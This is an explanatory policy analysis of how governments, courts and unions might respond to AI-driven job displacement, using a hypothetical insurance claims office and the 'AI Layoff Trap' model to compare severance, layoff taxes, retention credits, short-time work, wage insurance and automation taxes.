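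The definition matters more when benefits depend on it. A New Jersey bill would give people displaced by AI another 26 weeks of unemployment benefit, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. The state pays 60% of previous wages up to a cap, so a claims worker could get about $18,000 more, and the 50 together up to $900,000. Someone who lost the same job because sales fell would not get the extra benefit. Workers would therefore have a strong reason to say that AI was the cause. Employers would have a reason to deny it, because they would also have to give 90 days' notice of job losses caused by AI.

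A drafter can avoid disputes over whether AI caused a layoff by covering every layoff above a certain size. The rule then costs employers more, but it also helps workers who lost their jobs for other reasons.

### Severance and layoff taxes

Severance is money an employer pays a worker on dismissal. US federal law doesn't require any. Six months' pay for the 50 claims workers costs $30,000 each, or $1.5 million in total. This uses up nine months of the office's gain, leaving the office $500,000 ahead in the first year and $2 million in each later year. A worker who immediately finds a job at $45,000 could use the severance to make up the lost pay for two years.

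Most laws tie severance to length of service. New Jersey requires a week's pay per year of service in mass layoffs. China normally requires a month's pay per year, and twice that if the dismissal is unlawful. The table assumes that each of the 50 has worked at the office for ten years.

| Severance rule | Per worker | All 50 | Months of the office's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's | $11,500 | $577,000 | 3.5 |
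| Six months for everyone | $30,000 | $1.5 million | 9 |
| China's, lawful dismissal | $50,000 | $2.5 million | 15 |
| China's, unlawful dismissal | $100,000 | $5 million | 30 |

Severance pay that rises with length of service gives the most to people who have spent the longest learning one employer's work. But it makes recent hires the cheapest to dismiss, which is a drawback if AI already affects young workers most.

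A layoff tax of $20,000 per dismissal would cost the office $1 million, half of the first year's gain. The workers would get nothing directly, but the money could fund wage insurance, at $375,000 a year, for two years and eight months. A tax of $9,600 per dismissal would replace one year of the payroll and income tax that the 50 workers used to pay. A layoff tax and severance are each paid once, while the gain recurs every year, so both are more likely to share the gain than to save the jobs.

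The United States already has a weak layoff tax, because employers who lay off more people pay higher unemployment insurance contributions, up to a limit. Raising the limit would be simpler than creating a new tax. Ramzanali lists a layoff tax and a "displaced worker surcharge" among the 34 options. Ramzanali also cites a poll for the campaign group Working Families Power, in which 69% of working-class voters favoured taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI. The question was about large corporations, but many layoff taxes would also apply to an office of 100 people.

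The drafter has to choose between taxing dismissals and taxing any fall in the number of staff. A tax on dismissals doesn't cover posts left empty when people leave. If 15 people left an office in a year and none were replaced, a tax of $20,000 on each lost post would raise $300,000. But this second tax also falls on a firm that is shrinking because it has lost customers, and exempting such firms would bring back the argument about what caused the job losses.

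### Paying employers to keep people

A retention credit cuts an employer's tax for keeping staff. The office gains $40,000 a year for each worker it replaces, so the credit has to be worth at least that much per job to prevent the dismissals. Tax officials can't tell which 50 workers the office would have dismissed, so they have to pay the credit for all 100. That comes to $4 million a year, or $80,000 for each job saved, which is more than the salary.

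A cheaper design pays the office $2 million a year, but only if it keeps all 100 posts. The office would lose the whole amount if it dismissed anyone, so $20,000 per worker is enough. But offices that never planned to dismiss anyone would also claim the money, and an office that had to lose one worker for other reasons would then have no reason to keep the other 49.

A credit that is too small is the worst design. In 2021 the federal government paid employers up to $7,000 per worker per quarter to keep staff through the pandemic. At that rate for a full year, the claims office would lose $1.4 million in credits by dismissing the 50 but gain $2 million from AI, so it would dismiss them and still collect $1.4 million for the remaining staff.

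A milder version subsidises training. *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), a collection of outside researchers' proposals published by the AI company Anthropic, includes one from Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center. Sharfuddin points out that American firms can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but face limits on deducting the cost of training workers, and she proposes removing those limits. This would make retraining cheaper for the claims office but would not offset a $40,000 gain per worker.

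Short-time work spreads the loss across all staff. The office could put all 100 staff on half-time, and the government could replace 60% of the lost pay, which is roughly the German rate. Each worker would receive $30,000 from the office and $18,000 from the government, a fifth less in total than before. The government would pay $1.8 million a year, and the office would keep its entire $2 million gain unless the law made it contribute. Germany designed its scheme for temporary slumps and limits how long firms can use it. If the work doesn't come back, short-time pay only postpones the dismissals.

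### Chinese rulings against dismissal

American employers can usually dismiss workers for any reason the law doesn't forbid. A just-cause rule instead allows dismissal only on listed grounds. China has such a rule, and its courts have ruled that replacing a worker with AI is not one of those grounds.

In the best-documented case, AI models took over the work of a quality-assurance supervisor surnamed Zhou, who checked the output of AI models at a technology company for 25,000 yuan a month (about $3,640). The company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and, when he refused, dismissed him with an offer of 311,695 yuan, about a year's pay, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). China's Labor Contract Law allows dismissal if a "major change in the objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform.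 The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court held that this means events such as a merger or relocation, and that a job with a 40% pay cut was not a reasonable reassignment. The lower court had already ruled that saving money with AI is not a legal ground for dismissal, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026).

An arbitration panel in Beijing reached the same result for a map-data collector, reasoning that the company had chosen to adopt AI to stay competitive. A Guangzhou court ordered the employer of a graphic designer surnamed Wei to pay 35,000 yuan (about $5,200) on top of the 41,000 yuan it had already paid in severance, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). Judge Chen Shiyuan wrote that employers "cannot shift the risks associated with normal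 technological updates onto employees" and should offer other positions or training first.

Under these rulings, the employer has to prove a lawful reason for the dismissal, whether or not anyone proves that AI caused it. Zhou's company therefore lost even though it cited restructuring and reduced staffing. American disclosure laws, by contrast, depend on the employer admitting that AI was involved.

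The rulings offer workers limited security. The Guangzhou court awarded Wei money but did not order the company to rehire Wei, and $5,200 is a small sum to a company that saves a designer's salary every year. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the Chinese state lacks the capacity and the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously.

### Rules that a person must do the work

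The strictest rule reserves a task for humans. California now bars lawyers from handing core legal work such as drafting briefs to AI, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). SB 947, which Newsom signed the same day, only requires a human to corroborate a dismissal when an employer relies mainly on an automated system to make the decision (Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). The claims office could comply with SB 947 and still replace all 50 workers if a manager made the decision.

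A drafter has to specify how much of the task a person must do. Suppose 50 claims workers each settle 20 claims a day, or 1,000 in total. If the law only requires a person to approve each claim, and approval takes two minutes, one person can approve 240 in an eight-hour day. About four people could do the work of 50.

Unions have won some rules of this kind in contracts:

- **Ports.** The International Longshoremen's Association's contract for the US East and Gulf coasts, which runs until September 2030, bans equipment that works without any human involvement. Employers can introduce semi-automated equipment only with agreed staffing and protections for the workforce.
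- **Film and television.** The Writers Guild of America's 2023 agreement, which ran until May 2026, provided that AI could not count as a writer and that studios could not require writers to use it. It also set a minimum number of writers for many television shows, which protects jobs without having to define AI.
- **Car making.** The United Auto Workers' 2023 agreements with Ford, General Motors and Stellantis run until April 2028. They give workers the right to strike over plant closures, but a company can automate a plant without closing it.

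Dockworkers can win stricter terms than most workers because ships have to unload somewhere and a strike stops the cargo. Claims workers have much less power, since an office in another state or country can do the same work. Union contracts cover only the workplaces the union represents, and the union has to win the protection again each time a contract expires.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance for the 50 workers would cost $375,000 a year, less than a fifth of the office's gain. The office can automate immediately, and workers have a reason to accept a new job quickly because the payment starts only once they have one.

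The drafter has to set the share of lost pay to be covered, a time limit, a cap and any age limit. The American Trade Adjustment Assistance programme helped people who lost jobs to foreign competition. For workers aged 50 or over, it paid half the difference between their old and new pay for up to two years, with a maximum of $10,000. A claims worker would have reached that maximum after 16 months. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022.

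Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning have proposed a similar programme for people displaced by automation, starting at about $700 million a year. If AI displaces 155,000 people a year, the rate implied by employers' announcements in 2026, the programme would have about $4,500 per person for retraining and everything else. Two years of wage insurance at $7,500 a year would cost $2.3 billion for the same 155,000 people.

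Wage insurance does nothing for workers who can't find any job, and employers who know about the subsidy may offer lower wages.

### How employers get round the rules

The claims office could dismiss 25 people in January and 25 more five weeks later. California counts layoffs over 30 days, so the office would not have to file a state notice or mention AI. The federal Act adds together related layoffs within 90 days, so the workers would still get their warning. A state rule that also used 90 days would close most of this gap.

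The office could also staff its claims desk through an agency and end the contract when it brings in the AI. A June 2026 version of SB 951 counted independent contractors who had worked for an employer for at least six months. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group objected that contractors are a different kind of worker, and the enacted law leaves them out. Including them would stop employers from moving jobs to contractors in advance, but firms would have to give notice at the end of many ordinary contracts.

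The easiest way for employers to cut jobs is not to refill vacancies. SB 951 would have required employers to notify the state when AI led them to permanently stop hiring for an occupation. Lawmakers replaced this requirement with a single report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028. New York's bill would count unfilled jobs, but it relies on employers' own estimates, which critics quoted in the National Law Review consider a weakness.

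Employers can also pressure people to resign by cutting their pay or moving their workplace. A law can treat a large pay cut as a dismissal, as the Hangzhou court in effect did. A rule about dismissals does not affect a new company that uses AI from the start, because it has no staff to protect. If that company takes the claims office's customers, the office may have to close, and the 50 workers AI had not replaced would lose their jobs too.

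### The case for protection

An employer ignores some of the costs of a dismissal because other people bear them. The treasury loses $480,000 a year in tax from the 50 workers and pays their benefits. A worker who moves to a $45,000 job loses $150,000 over ten years. The economists Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole argue that employers should pay for the unemployment benefits their layoffs cause, so that they dismiss someone only when the saving is greater than that cost. This argument supports a moderate layoff tax, but not a ban on the change.

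Job protection also preserves skills. An experienced claims worker knows which repair shops inflate their bills, and the office would need that knowledge again if the AI performed badly or the supplier doubled its price. But the office already has its own reasons to consider this, so preserving skills justifies a rule only if managers tend to underestimate the risk of losing them.

A protected job also keeps the purpose and routine that a basic income would not replace, though it may provide less of either if everyone knows a machine could do it. Notice and retraining at least let people move on without a sudden break. They also spread out the job search, so that fifty claims workers in the same town don't all start competing for the same few vacancies in the same week.

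### The case against, and replies

Rules that delay automation slow productivity growth. Keeping the 50 workers at the claims office costs the country up to $2 million of output a year, but very little if they would otherwise be out of work. Strict rules therefore make more sense in a slump than at full employment, and a legislature could apply them only when unemployment passes a set level. Sixty days' notice costs so little that it is reasonable at any time.

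Firms that face competition from elsewhere may not survive a ban. If the office has to keep charging $8 million while a foreign rival uses AI and charges $6 million, the office will lose its customers and eventually 100 jobs instead of 50. Severance is safer for such firms because it is a one-off cost that they can plan for.

Business groups object to the timing and cost of even the mild rules. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that SB 951 pre-empted a review of the state's layoff-notice law that Newsom had ordered in May 2026. That would be a good reason to wait before requiring severance pay, which Newsom told officials to review in the same order, but a disclosure rule produces some of the information the review needs.

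The most serious objection is that job protection does nothing for job applicants and may even harm them, because an employer who knows that dismissing someone will cost $30,000 has a reason not to hire. Exempting new staff would make employers less reluctant to hire, but those staff would then be the first to be dismissed. SB 951 once included a right for displaced workers to bid first for other vacancies at the same employer, which would also have put outside applicants at a disadvantage.

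The government can partly address this objection by spending the revenue from a layoff tax on applicants. The think tank American Compass has proposed paying employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee position. The $1 million from the claims office would pay for 100 such positions for a year, though some employers would claim the money for people they planned to train anyway.

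## Judging job protection by its record

Governments and courts have restricted dismissals for decades, and economists have measured the effects on employed workers and job seekers. Most of this evidence comes from recessions and ordinary turnover. Studies of AI are newer and cover only a few years of its effects.

### What a lost job costs

Job protection is meant to prevent earnings losses that last much longer than unemployment. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan measured these losses in *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), using Pennsylvania earnings records from the 1970s and 1980s. They followed people who had worked for one employer for at least six years and then left a firm that was shrinking sharply. In the long run, these people earned about 25% a year less than they would have otherwise. Losses were large even for those who found jobs at similar firms,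 so some of their earlier pay must have depended on staying with the old employer.

*Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Steven Davis and Till von Wachter, 2011) adds up the earnings American men lost over the 20 years after a mass layoff, giving less weight to later years. The total was 1.4 years of previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6% at the time of the layoff, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. That is $84,000 or $168,000 for a claims worker. For all 50 it is $4.2 million or $8.4 million, about two or four years of the office's gain from AI. Six months' severance pay would cover about a third of the smaller loss.

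Actual severance rules are less generous than that. In rich countries, a worker with four years' service gets an average of 1.3 months' notice and 1.1 months' pay, according to *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* (Georgieff, 2026), a chapter of the OECD's yearly report on employment. For a claims worker, the severance pay would be about $5,500.

Notice may do more for workers than delay the loss of their job. Georgieff cites a Swedish study in which workers with longer notice spent less time out of work and earned more in their next job. They also searched for jobs more effectively during the notice period than once unemployed.

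Workers who lose their jobs can still fare badly in countries with strict dismissal rules. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau and colleagues, 2023) uses the same method to compare displaced workers in seven European countries. Those in Italy, Spain and Portugal, which all have strict dismissal rules, lost three times as much in earnings as those in Denmark and Sweden, mainly because fewer of them found another job. Southern Europe's weaker economies may explain much of the gap. But if strict rules also discourage hiring, they would make job losses rarer but more damaging.

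### American courts and the right to dismiss

The best natural experiment on dismissal rules comes from the United States, where employers could traditionally dismiss workers for almost any reason. From the late 1970s, state courts began to recognise three main exceptions:

- **Implied contract.** An employer that has promised job security, for instance in a staff handbook, has to keep the promise.
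- **Public policy.** An employer can't dismiss someone for, say, refusing to break the law.
- **Good faith.** An employer can't dismiss someone in bad faith, for instance to avoid paying a pension that is about to fall due.

Because the courts acted at different times, economists can compare states that had just adopted an exception with states that had not. If the share of people in work falls by 0.5 percentage points in the states that adopted it and rises by 0.2 points in the others, the estimated effect is a fall of 0.7 points.

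Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006) used this method in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws* and found that the implied-contract exception reduced state employment rates by 0.8% to 1.7%. In a state with 3 million workers, that is 24,000 to 51,000 jobs. The early losses fell mostly on women and less-educated workers, who change jobs often. The working-paper version also includes younger workers in this group. Later, the losses shifted to older and better-educated workers, who are the most likely to sue. The other two exceptions had no reliable effect on employment or wages.

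*Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (Autor, Kerr and Kugler, 2007) studied the same court decisions using Census Bureau data on individual workplaces. After a state adopted the protections, fewer workers moved in and out of jobs and fewer new firms started. Workplaces used more capital per worker but produced less with a given amount of labour and capital.

Their working paper, *Do Employment Protections Reduce Productivity?* (2007), found that employment grew strongly after the courts acted, which contradicts the other study. The three economists called their own findings "suggestive but tentative". The American evidence therefore points to a modest loss of jobs, but the size of that loss remains uncertain.

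Employers could avoid the implied-contract exception by rewriting their handbooks. That wouldn't exempt them from a just-cause rule like China's, which could therefore reduce employment by more than the American estimates imply.

### Fewer dismissals, fewer openings

Suppose the insurers in a city employ 1,000 claims workers. Each year 150 of them leave or lose their jobs, and the insurers hire 150 of the 300 people who apply. If a dismissal rule cuts both departures and hires to 110, the city still has 1,000 claims workers, but an applicant's chance of a job falls from 50% to 37%.

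According to Georgieff's review, many studies confirm that dismissal rules reduce layoffs, hiring and voluntary resignations. TUAC (2026), which represents trade unions at the OECD, argues that the falls in hiring and in job losses largely cancel out, so strict rules don't systematically raise unemployment, and that they prevent it from spiking in recessions. That is a fair description of the totals, but the rules help some people keep their jobs while making it harder for others to get one.

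Italy's 1990 reform shows the same trade-off. It raised the cost of unfair dismissal for firms with fewer than 15 employees and left the rules for larger firms unchanged. Adriana Kugler and Giovanni Pica, in *Effects of Employment Protection on Worker and Job Flows* (2008), found that both hiring and departures fell in small firms relative to large ones, and that fewer small firms opened. Protecting one group can also shift the risk of dismissal to another. Georgieff cites evidence that firms barred from dismissing older workers may dismiss younger ones instead.

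Like the first American study, a study of firms in OECD countries casts doubt on the claim that total employment hardly changes. The University of Marburg's *New Working Paper* (2026) describes this research, in which Matjaž Koman and colleagues used 164,048 yearly observations. Stricter rules made a firm's employment respond less to swings in its output, as TUAC would expect, but also reduced the number of people it employed. A study of firms can miss new jobs at employers outside its sample, so national employment might still hardly change.

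Strict rules also have a drawback that doesn't appear in employment figures. Several studies in Georgieff's review find that fewer workers move from unproductive firms to productive ones under such rules, which slows productivity growth and leaves a smaller gain to share.

### Temporary workers in Italy, Portugal and Spain

When permanent staff are expensive to dismiss, employers turn to temporary contracts. In every OECD country with data, an employer can let a fixed-term contract run out with few or no restrictions. A workforce can then split into protected permanent staff and temporary staff who bear the job losses in each downturn. Temporary staff also tend to get less training, because their employers don't expect to keep them.

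Portugal in 2009, Italy in 2018 and Spain in 2022 responded by making temporary contracts harder to use. According to Georgieff's summary of the research, temporary employment fell in all three countries, permanent employment generally rose, and total employment changed little. Temporary workers made up 24% to 27% of Spain's employees between 2015 and 2021, and about 15% or 16% by 2024.

The reforms have not closed the gap with the EU countries in the OECD, where the average is 12%. Spain's restrictions were also fairly strict on paper before 2022, but many employers ignored them, and temporary workers had little reason to risk a court case against an employer who might renew their contract. A rule on AI dismissals that covered only permanent staff would invite the same response.

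### Short-time work in two recessions

Short-time work partly replaces the pay that staff lose when their hours are cut. Its purpose is labour hoarding, which means keeping more staff than the firm needs during a slump so that it doesn't have to hire and train new people afterwards.

European governments have used short-time work on a large scale. *Subsidizing Labor Hoarding in Recessions* (Giupponi and Landais, 2022) reports that about 5% of employees in Germany and Italy were on short-time work in the recession after the 2008 financial crisis. In April 2020 the figures were 15% in Germany, 31% in Italy and 35% in France. The United States relied more on benefits for people already laid off, and its unemployment rate reached nearly 15% that month.

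Germany's short-time work scheme became famous because unemployment barely rose in 2009, even though output fell by about 5%. *Does short-time work save jobs?* (Almut Balleer and colleagues, 2016) concluded that the scheme saved jobs at a reasonable cost where firms could count on permanent rules that applied in any downturn. It found that the extra concessions ministers added during the crisis had no effect. This is a reason for governments worried about AI to write the rules before layoffs start.

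Giupponi and Landais provide the most careful test, using Italian social security records. Italy's scheme covered firms above a certain size in some industries but not in others, so the researchers could compare covered firms with similar firms that weren't covered. Firms in the scheme cut hours a great deal and kept many more people on the payroll than firms outside it.

The scheme's benefits shrank when a firm's trouble lasted. Giupponi and Landais found that less productive firms were more likely to join, which reduced the scheme's long-run value to workers. When the slump persisted, the scheme also held back other firms that could have hired the same people. According to Bocconi University, they suggest making employers pay part of the cost to discourage weak firms from joining.

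The claims office example shows why the length of the problem matters. Suppose a slump halves the office's work for two years. Putting all 100 staff on half-time would cost the government $3.6 million and the staff $2.4 million in lost pay, or $6 million in total. Dismissing 50 people would cost those workers $4.2 million in lifetime earnings if jobs were plentiful and $8.4 million if they were scarce, before counting unemployment benefits and lost tax. Short-time work is therefore the better choice in a deep recession, but the two options are close in a mild one.

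If AI has taken over the work permanently, spending the same $1.8 million a year only postpones the dismissals. The scheme could help during a transition if the law set an end date and staff used the free hours to retrain, but the Italian evidence doesn't show whether that would work.

### Whether strict rules slow automation

In theory, dismissal rules could either slow or speed up automation. A firm that has to pay to dismiss workers gains less from replacing them with a machine. But a firm choosing between a new employee and a machine may prefer the machine, because it can stop using the machine without risking a court case.

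Research on industrial robots finds both effects. *Robots and Labor Regulation* (Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto, 2022) compared industries in 19 countries between 2006 and 2016. Countries with strict dismissal rules generally adopted fewer robots, but the pattern weakened or reversed in industries with a lot of expensive equipment. Workers in those industries have more bargaining power because a dispute leaves costly machines idle, and strict rules make the workers harder to replace. Employers can avoid the risk of such disputes by using robots. The results held only for rules that limit the grounds for dismissal, not for procedural rules, so paperwork and consultation requirements alone probably make little difference.

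The evidence so far suggests that strict job protection rules slow the adoption of AI. Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, studied 24 industries in 15 EU countries from 2021 to 2025. Any effect should be strongest in industries where people change jobs often, so they multiplied each country's strictness score by the rate at which workers join and leave each industry in the United States. American rates are useful because European law can't have influenced them.

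When this combined measure was one standard deviation higher, the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI was 0.54 standard deviations lower. If industries followed a bell curve, that would move an industry from the middle to about the 30th percentile. The measure's link with using no AI was too weak to distinguish from chance. Strict rules may therefore do more to stop firms from reorganising around AI than to stop them from trying it.

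Canton (2026), in *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption*, a European Commission paper, reaches a similar conclusion from a survey of firms in OECD countries. Stricter job protection was linked to lower adoption of AI and other technologies that require restructuring. The link was weaker for digital tools that a firm can add without reorganising, and strongest among large, established firms. This fits the worry that a new company with no staff to protect could overtake one whose jobs are protected.

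Both studies measure associations, and countries with strict rules differ from others in ways that are hard to control for. Cette and colleagues also found that firms with more staff training used more AI, and they note that job protection can encourage firms to train people. Norway is a counterexample to any simple rule, because it has both strong job protection and some of the highest AI use in the world.

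### Young workers and AI under different rules

If AI makes firms cautious about hiring, strict dismissal rules could make them more so. Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested this with hundreds of millions of job advertisements from 39 countries, according to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026). After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, advertisements for occupations with many tasks that AI can do fell by 6.1% on average, and by more in countries with stricter protection. This is probably because firms hesitate to hire someone whose job AI might soon do if they can't easily dismiss them later. Advertisements fell less in countries with better digital infrastructure.

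The results are different for numbers of employees. *Across the Atlantic* (Bagnoli, Bouquet and colleagues, 2026) used online résumés to track staff at large firms in the United States and the European Union. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared the groups within each firm. The table shows how much early-career employment had changed by October 2025, relative to the least exposed group.

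| Workers | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Entry-level, most exposed fifth | −3.2% | −3.1% |
| Entry-level, next fifth | −2.8% | −2.8% |
| Junior, most exposed fifth | −4.0% | −5.3% |
| Junior, next fifth | −5.0% | −5.1% |

Europe's stricter rules do not seem to have protected early-career workers, or to have left them much worse off than their American counterparts. This is compatible with the larger fall in job advertisements in Europe, because if European firms hire fewer people but also lose fewer, employment can end up at the same level as in America, as the older research would predict. But the European figure averages countries with very different rules, and many multinational firms appear in both samples.

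The Nordic countries allow a closer comparison, and their results do not match the strictness of their rules. Hernæs and Kostøl (2026), in *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?*, used Norway's complete records of private-sector employment up to February 2026. Since October 2022, employment had grown by 0.1% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.3% in the least exposed. They found no general decline in employment among young workers in exposed jobs, although the estimate is imprecise and young workers' employment did fall in some occupations, such as software development.

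Facius and Iacono (2026), in *Labor Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also studied Norway and found small falls for young workers that could be due to chance. When they reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had arrived earlier, most of the estimated effects grew, so at least part of the decline must be an older trend. Iacono says in AlphaGalileo's *AI Is Not Displacing Young Job Seekers* that it is "simply too early to tell".

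Hernæs and Kostøl also summarise work on the neighbouring countries. In Sweden, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations had fallen 5.5% by the first half of 2025, though higher interest rates may explain part of that. In Denmark, where employers can dismiss staff fairly easily, researchers compared workers who used AI chatbots with those who didn't and ruled out effects larger than 2% on pay or employment. Finnish studies found no clear effect either.

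So far, firms appear to have adjusted to AI mainly by hiring less. These studies therefore test the main drawback of job protection, its harm to applicants, much better than its main benefit, preventing or delaying dismissals. No country with strict job protection has yet been through a large wave of dismissals caused by AI.

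## Checking what each policy does to a firm's decision to replace workers

Because no large wave of AI dismissals has happened yet, economists have to use models to predict how firms would respond to each policy. One widely debated model comes from *The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk of the University of Pennsylvania and Gerry Tsoukalas of Boston University. They conclude that competing firms replace more workers than is good even for the firms' owners, and that only a tax on automation fully corrects this.

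### Why competing firms replace too many workers

Suppose seven firms sell to the same customers, including the firms' own workers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving. The worker then has less to spend, but the firm bears only a seventh of the lost sales, and the other six bear the rest.

The formulas need six quantities. The wage for a task is w, and AI does the same task at a cost of c, so the saving is s = w − c. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the firms' products. A displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost pay from a new job or from benefits. Each replaced task therefore reduces the firms' total sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. There are N firms, and k measures friction, the cost of reorganising work around AI, which rises with each further task. The share of tasks that each firm automates is

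α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

The share that would give the owners of all the firms the highest joint profit is

α* = (s − ℓ) / k

Falk and Tsoukalas give an example with a wage of 1, an AI cost of 0.30, a spending share of 0.5, income replacement of 0.30, seven firms and friction of 1. Automating a task saves a firm 0.70 and reduces sales across the seven firms by 0.35, of which the firm itself loses 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 65% of its tasks, although the owners as a group would earn the most if every firm automated 35%.

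To put this in dollars, suppose each firm starts with 100 workers, each doing one task for $60,000 a year. The AI then costs $18,000 a year per job, close to the $20,000 the claims office pays. The table compares each firm's profit with what it would earn if no firm automated.

| What the seven firms do | Change in yearly profit |
|---|---|
| All automate 35% | +$367,500 each |
| One automates 65%, six stay at 35% | +$637,500 for the one, +$277,500 for each of the six |
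| All automate 65% | +$97,500 each |
| Six automate 65%, one stays at 35% | −$172,500 for the one |

Going from 35% to 65% adds $270,000 to a firm's profit whatever the others do, and costs each of the other six $90,000. Every firm therefore goes to 65%, and they all end up with about a quarter of the gain they could have had. An agreement to hold back wouldn't last, because each firm would profit by breaking it. If six of the seven firms did keep to an agreement, they would choose 40%, but the seventh would still choose 65%.

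The gap grows with the number of firms. A single firm would bear all the lost sales, so it would stop at 35%. Two firms would each automate 52.5%, and a hundred firms would each automate nearly 70%.

### Running the policies through the formula

A policy changes the firm's decision only if it changes the saving from replacing a worker or the firm's share of the lost sales.

| Policy | Share of tasks automated | Who gets the money |
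|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | |
| Basic income from general taxes | 65% | Everyone |
| Tax on profits | 65% | The government |
| Severance of 0.1 ($6,000 a year per replaced job) | 56% | Displaced workers, $334,000 per firm |
| Data-centre tax that adds 0.1 ($6,000) to AI's cost per job | 55% | Host communities, $330,000 per firm |
| Automation tax of 0.30 ($18,000 a year per replaced job) | 35% | The government, $630,000 per firm |

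Falk and Tsoukalas provide the formulas for every row except the data-centre tax. The separate calculation for that row treats the tax as a higher price for AI and assumes that customers pay all of it.

A basic income adds the same amount to total spending whether or not a firm replaces anyone, so the firm sells more either way and its best choice is still 65%. A tax on profits takes the same percentage of a large profit as of a small one, so the most profitable choice before tax is also the most profitable after it. In practice, a profits tax can discourage investment, which the model leaves out.

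The result about basic income has drawn the most criticism. Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, argues in Forward Future that Falk and Tsoukalas found no effect because they defined basic income as a constant. He thinks regular cash would help displaced workers retrain, start businesses or hold out for a better job, which would raise η. Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their result doesn't cover every design of basic income.

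Even if Santens is right about η, the layoffs would continue. Suppose cash and better jobs replaced half of the income that displaced workers still lose, raising η from 0.30 to 0.65. Firms would then automate 67.5% of tasks, slightly more than before, because each layoff would reduce their sales by less. But the joint optimum would rise to 52.5%, so the gap between the two would halve. The layoffs would do less damage, which would satisfy Santens, since he wants automation to go as fast as it safely can. The trial in Texas and Illinois, however, gave little evidence that cash leads to better jobs.

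A basic income could also make the problem worse if it replaced unemployment benefits. If η fell to 0.10, firms would automate 64% and the joint optimum would drop to 25%, widening the gap from 30 points to 39. Falk and Tsoukalas also suggest that the extra spending could attract more firms, so that each bears a smaller share of the lost sales. That effect is small here, since doubling the number of firms to 14 raises automation only from 65% to 67.5%.

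Severance works better because it directly reduces the firm's saving from replacing a worker, and it also gives displaced workers money to spend. Six months' pay, $30,000, spread over five years is $6,000 a year. To bring automation down to 35%, severance would have to be about $19,400 a year, or $97,000 over five years. This is close to what a Chinese employer would owe a claims worker for an unlawful dismissal after ten years' service.

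A retention credit of $18,000 for each job a firm keeps would have the same effect on automation as the automation tax, but the government would pay out $1.17 million per firm instead of collecting $630,000.

### What a data-centre tax adds

No data-centre tax now in force would add anything close to $6,000 to an $18,000 AI bill. If computing makes up 30% of the bill, as it does at the claims office, a tax would have to more than double the cost of computing to add that much. Virginia's electricity tax adds about 1% to a data centre's costs, or $54 a year to the AI that replaces one worker, which would lower automation from 65% to 64.9%. Adding Loudoun County's property and equipment taxes and a full sales tax on servers would lower it to about 64%. At realistic rates, a data-centre tax would therefore raise money for host communities but do little to slow layoffs.

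A tax rate high enough to slow layoffs would also discourage uses of AI that displace nobody. In Chicago Booth Review's *How Taxing AI Could Save Jobs*, the economist Raghuram Rajan imagines Jill, who wants to sell driftwood furniture but can't afford a web programmer and an accountant. She can start the business if AI does both jobs. Suppose the AI costs her $3,000 a year and is worth $3,500 to her. A tax that raised the price by a third, to $4,000, would stop her from opening the business, and no programmer or accountant would gain a client.

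The tax can't easily separate the two kinds of use, because an electricity meter can't show what a data centre's computers are doing. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of a search engine, whose results produce data that companies later use to train AI models. It's unclear whether the electricity used for those searches counts as electricity for AI.

### Making an automation tax work

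The formula for the right tax per task is

τ = ℓ(1 − 1/N)

This charge equals the lost sales that fall on the other six firms, 0.30 in the example. Economists call such a charge a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed making people pay for the harm they cause others.

Support for the tax depends partly on how the government uses the revenue. If it returns the revenue to the firms in equal shares, each firm earns $367,500 more than if nobody automated, which is the best result the firms can reach jointly. If it keeps the revenue, each firm earns $262,500 less than if nobody automated, and owners would prefer the untaxed race to 65%, in which they gain $97,500.

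Giving the tax revenue to displaced workers lowers the right tax, because they spend some of the money and each layoff does less harm. In the example, the right tax is then 0.21, or $12,600 a year for each replaced job. Firms automate about 45% of tasks, and each displaced worker receives the $12,600 on top of the 30% of their pay that they recover elsewhere.

The hard part is counting the tasks. Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax officials could use payroll and purchasing records. These show what AI a firm bought and how many people left, but not whether the AI did their work. A new company that uses AI from the start would escape the tax, just as it would escape dismissal rules. Falk and Tsoukalas also warn that firms could move the automated work abroad, and suggest border charges like those for carbon.

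Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All, and the Tax*, would let firms avoid the tax by sharing the gains from automation. A firm could move its staff to a four-day week at full pay, cut its prices or pay its displaced workers. Payments to displaced workers fit the model best, since they replace lost spending. The four-day week option needs careful drafting. If a firm could automate 65% of tasks and escape the whole tax by giving the remaining staff a shorter week, the extra AI and reorganisation would cost it about 7% of its original payroll, compared with 19.5% for the tax. Most firms would choose the shorter week, and 65% of the workers would still lose their jobs.

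### Where the lost spending goes

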